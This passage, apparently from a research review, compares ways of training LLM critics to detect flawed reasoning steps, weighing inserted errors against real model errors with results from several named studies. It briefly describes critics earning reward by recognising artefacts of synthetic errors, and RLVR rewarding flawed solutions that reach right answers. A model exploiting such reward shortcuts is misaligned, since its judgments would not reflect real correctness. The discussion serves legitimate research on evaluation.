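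The critic beats the teacher by less than two points on each test. Its prompts also include the correct answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to judge the conclusion, and its scores can't be compared with DeepCritic's. Most of its improvement on the first test came from fewer false alarms. Before training, it caught 97.9% of the flawed solutions, but only 69.4% of its alarms were justified. After training, it caught 91.4%, and 87.5% of its alarms were justified. The untrained model had often objected to trivial things, such as an unsimplified fraction.

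The critic then served as part of the reward in RLVR. A sound solution earned 1, a flawed one with the right answer 0, and one with a wrong answer −1. Training weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, so flawed solutions with right answers get a positive weight when wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and a negative weight when sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 42.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 38.9% under ordinary RLVR. Of its right answers, 7.1% had flawed reasoning, compared with 15.5% under ordinary RLVR. Qwen3-32B judged which solutions were flawed, and it had also labelled the critic's training data, so the two may miss the same errors. A manual check of only 20 solutions per model also found fewer flawed ones with the critic, two compared with four under ordinary RLVR.

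### Why inserted errors fall short

Data with inserted errors has the most certain labels but gives the weakest results. Chi and Wang trained Llama 3.1 8B as a process reward model on their logic chains and tested it on the math problems in ProcessBench. Its average F1 rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 chains and to 19.2 with 20,000.

The increase suggests some transfer from invented logic puzzles to mathematics, but the final score is very low. In the DeepCritic tests on ProcessBench, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B averaged 19.6 with only a prompt and no training as a critic. The score of 4.1 comes from an untrained model rating steps in a format it had never practised, so much of the gain may come from learning the format.

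The range of errors is also narrow. Three confusions about "and", "or" and "exactly one" account for 54% of the 20,000 chains. A critic that learns to spot these has learned little about false trigonometric identities or missing cases. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the errors that models make in open-ended reasoning.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared real and inserted errors more directly in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*. They looked for answers that cite the wrong cell or omit a row that should have been counted. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 critic on mistakes that a larger Qwen model had made on one dataset of table questions, with labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The critic's F1 (here the usual combination of precision and recall) rose from 69.5 to 78.2 on answers from three models to three sets of questions. It improved in every setting,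 including those not seen in training.

Another copy of the critic learned from four types of error that a program had inserted. It improved when either the model that wrote the answers or the set of questions was familiar, but it got worse on questions about financial reports and on answers by Llama 4 Scout, a model that doesn't reason at length. Yang, Zhu and colleagues think it had learned peculiarities of the inserted errors, which would explain the pattern. A rule that inserts errors leaves regular traces, and a critic can earn its reward by recognising them.

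Inserted errors are also easier to find than real ones. For *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) collected solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, some with right answers and some with wrong ones. GPT-4o inserted errors into those with right answers and adjusted the later steps to match. Seven models then labelled each step as correct, wrong, or valid in itself but dependent on an earlier error. On GSM8K, GPT-4o labelled 75.3% of the steps correctly in solutions with inserted errors and 53.8% in solutions with real ones. All seven models did better on the inserted errors on all four problem sets, by 5 to 23 percentage points.

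Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that altered solutions are not a reliable proxy for real errors and may make critics look better than they are. Part of the gap could arise because the altered solutions come from easier problems. GPT-4o altered correct solutions to problems that Llama could solve, while the real errors come from problems Llama got wrong, and critics also do better on easier problems. Any dataset made by inserting errors into a model's correct solutions has this bias, which is another reason to expect critics trained on inserted errors to do poorly on real ones.

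The same study improved critics without training them by having the model first identify which earlier steps each step depends on, then judge the step using only those. This raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on GSM8K from 68.5% to 79.8%. The models called steps wrong more often, although most also rejected more correct steps.

### What correct worked solutions leave out

A correct solution for tan 315° can teach a model that the sine is negative in the fourth quadrant. It contains no wrong step, so it can't show the model how to respond to the claim that the sine is positive. A flawed solution with a labelled error can, because it marks the line the model should reject in text that looks plausible and may even reach the right conclusion.

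It also penalizes a critic for agreeing too readily. Untrained critics accept too much, as the SCRIT critic did without a reference solution, and StepWiser's critic went back to accepting most steps when slightly more than half of its labels were positive. In SCRIT's smaller tests, critics trained on three flawed solutions for every correct one scored 41.0, while those trained on the reverse ratio scored 38.1. A training set containing only correct solutions is the extreme case of the reverse ratio.

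Training on answers alone doesn't seem to make a model more careful either. Yang, Zhu and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version that other researchers had trained by RLVR on table questions. The trained version answered 76.1% of the questions correctly, up from 43.3%, but misread the table in 19.3% of its responses, up from 17.6%.

Training data can include examples of error detection without labels. For instance, the R1 traces used to train distilled models contain errors being caught, although nobody has marked where they are. Labelled data makes it possible to check whether an objection targets the right step, and it can include other models' mistakes as well as the teacher's.
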